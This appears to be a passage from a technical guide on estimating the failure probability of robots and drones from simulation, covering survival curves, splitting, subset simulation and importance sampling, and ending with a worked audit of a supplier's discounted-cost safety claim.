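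The reviewer can extend the result only by knowing, from the physics or from longer tests, that the risk per step does not rise. Each later stretch of 100 steps is then at least as safe as the first, for robots that reach it. If q is the failure probability over the first 100 steps,

P(failure within 1,000 steps) ≤ 1 − (1 − q)^10

With q = 0.1%, the bound is about 1%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes 29,943 short runs without a failure, or 2.99 million steps, almost the same number as in 2,995 full missions. Short runs may finish sooner if they run in parallel, but they don't reduce the amount of simulation, and they require an assumption that full missions don't.

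Pooling the steps from runs of different lengths gives a failure rate per step. Converting this rate into a mission's failure probability requires an assumption about how the risk changes over time. ASTM, a standards organisation, treats an unknown proportion and an unknown rate as separate cases when no events have occurred.

Failure times help to check the assumption that the risk of failure is constant over time. To draw a survival curve, the reviewer starts at 100% and, at each step with a failure, multiplies the current value by the share of running robots that survive that step. A run that stops for an unrelated reason counts as running until it stops. A constant risk gives a straight line on a logarithmic vertical axis. Wear makes the line bend downwards, and faults that mostly appear at start-up make it flatten out.

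The table shows three patterns for 3,000 robots. In the wear column, a robot's risk per step is proportional to the number of steps it has run.

| Robots still running after | Constant risk | Wear | Start-up faults only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 2,970 | 2,970 | 2,970 |
| 500 steps | 2,854 | 2,336 | 2,970 |
| 1,000 steps | 2,714 | 1,104 | 2,970 |

A test that stops at step 100 may reveal some curvature if it includes enough failures, but it can't show what happens later. The line can also flatten without any individual robot becoming safer. If a few robots start on ice and soon fail, the survivors are mostly robots that were never in much danger.

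Real robots accumulate wear across missions, but simulators usually start every run with a new robot. The horizontal axis should therefore show total operating time for real robots. Gradual changes in the surroundings, such as a warehouse getting busier, need a separate plot of the share of failed missions by date.

### Simulating rare failures

To check a limit of one in a million, the reviewer would need about 3 million missions without a catastrophic failure. Rare-event simulation can reduce this number by concentrating on runs that are likely to fail.

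One method, splitting, divides the path to failure into levels. For a drone, these might be increasing angles of tilt. The simulator saves each run that reaches the first level, restarts copies of it from there, and measures what share reach the next level. López and Azarbahram (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks*, write the probability of failure within a fixed time as the product of these shares. If 10% of runs get through each of six stages, the product is one in a million. According to their approximation, 5,400 runs per stage, or 32,400 partial runs in total, give a standard error of about 10% of the true value. Without splitting, the same precision would take about 100 million whole missions. The approximation ignores that many of the copies share an ancestor, so it is wise to repeat the whole procedure several times and compare the results.

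The simulator has to save its complete state and continue each copy with fresh, independent random numbers. The levels also have to track the real danger. If half of the drone's failures come from a motor that stops without warning, a simulation with levels based on tilt would almost never include such a failure, and its estimate would usually be about half the true risk.

Dengler, Budde and Carnevali (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting*, note that with too few levels most runs die out before reaching failure, and with too many the overhead becomes large. They study systems with ageing parts, where the danger depends on which parts have failed and how long each part has been running, so the saved state has to include those ages. Their method also stops runs that can no longer fail within the time left.

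Subset simulation is a related method that draws new samples within each level from a Markov chain. *SCARCE* (2026) explains that the computation it needs grows with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the failure probability, instead of with 1/p. The result is unbiased only if the chain has converged to the correct distribution at each level.

Importance sampling simulates dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then weights the failures to correct for this. If gusts occur on 1% of missions, the reviewer can simulate them on 50% and give each failure in a gust a weight of 0.01/0.50 = 0.02. Each failure in calm air gets a weight of 0.99/0.50 = 1.98. The average weight over all simulated missions, counting successes as 0, estimates the true failure probability.

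This requires knowing how likely each condition is in reality and in the test. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, keep the weights from becoming too large by drawing a fixed share of the tests from the normal conditions. If that share is half, no weight exceeds 2. The Clopper–Pearson bound no longer applies because the outcomes aren't simply 0 or 1, so they prove a different one. With confidence 1 − β,

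P(failure) ≤ Z + √(2V · ln(2/β) / N) + 7W · ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1))

where Z and V are the mean and variance of the weighted outcomes, W is the largest possible weight and N is the number of runs.

Because of the last term, this bound requires many runs when the limit is small. With W = 2 and 95% confidence, getting below 0.1% takes 17,216 runs even if none fails, compared with 2,995 ordinary missions. The method is more useful when failures occur and the reviewer wants a precise estimate. In a test with a car braking behind another, Dietrich and colleagues found that the gap between their bound and the true failure probability shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, compared with 1/√N for the ordinary binomial bound.

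Their method changes only the starting conditions. Changing the random events at every step is harder, because each run's weight is then a product over all its steps. Suppose the reviewer raises a robot's chance of slipping from 1% to 2% on each of 1,000 steps. A failed run with 10 slips then counts about 1,100 times as much as a failed run with 20, so a few runs can dominate the estimate. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) says that earlier importance sampling methods do not scale to long missions with many possible states, and proposes an adaptive method for these cases.

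### A worked audit

Suppose a supplier reports that a policy has a discounted cost of 0.0099 at γ = 0.99, against a limit of 0.01, and that it failed in 30 of 3,000 runs of 100 steps each. Deployments last 1,000 steps, and the owner wants at most 1% of them to fail. Failure is permanent and costs 1 on entry, so the undiscounted expected cost over a deployment would equal the probability of failure. The reported figures don't establish that probability, because discounting gives later failures less weight and the runs are only a tenth as long as a deployment.

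If the risk per step is constant and the discounted sum D has no end, the earlier formula for D gives

p = D(1 − γ) / (1 − γD) = 0.000099 / 0.9902 ≈ 1/10,000

At that risk, 0.995% of 100-step runs fail, which is 29.85 in 3,000. The reported 30 failures agree with this almost exactly. The discounted cost is also below its limit, as claimed. But the share of deployments that would fail is

1 − 0.9999^1000 = 9.5%

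or more than nine times what the owner accepts. Sampling error could make it worse. The 95% upper bound on the failure probability over 100 steps is about 1.35%, which at a constant risk corresponds to 12.7% over 1,000 steps.

The reviewer should also ask where the 0.0099 came from. If the risk is constant, failures in the first 100 steps contribute only 0.0063, so the other 0.0036 must come from longer runs that the supplier didn't report, from a critic, or from a formula that assumes a constant risk. Alternatively, the sum may stop at step 100 and all 30 robots may have failed on their second transition, which would give a discounted cost of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. These would be start-up faults, and perhaps only 1% of deployments would fail. The reviewer could use the 30 failure times to tell which explanation is right.

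If the risk per step may change, the reviewer can't put a useful upper bound on the share of deployments that fail. With the pattern of wear in the survival table, 63% would fail. If the risk were constant for the first 100 steps and every surviving robot's battery then died on step 600, 100% would fail. Those battery failures would add only 0.0024 to the discounted cost, bringing it to 0.0087, still within the limit. Correcting for discounting doesn't help, because multiplying 0.0099 by about 23,000 gives a bound far above 100%. The short runs support a lower bound of 0.7%, with 95% confidence, because a robot that fails within 100 steps also fails within 1,000.

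The owner could get a direct answer from full-length runs. If the true failure probability is 9.5%, just 30 of them have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. Showing with 95% confidence that the probability is at most 1% takes 299 runs without a failure. That is 299,000 steps, about as many as the supplier used for the short runs.
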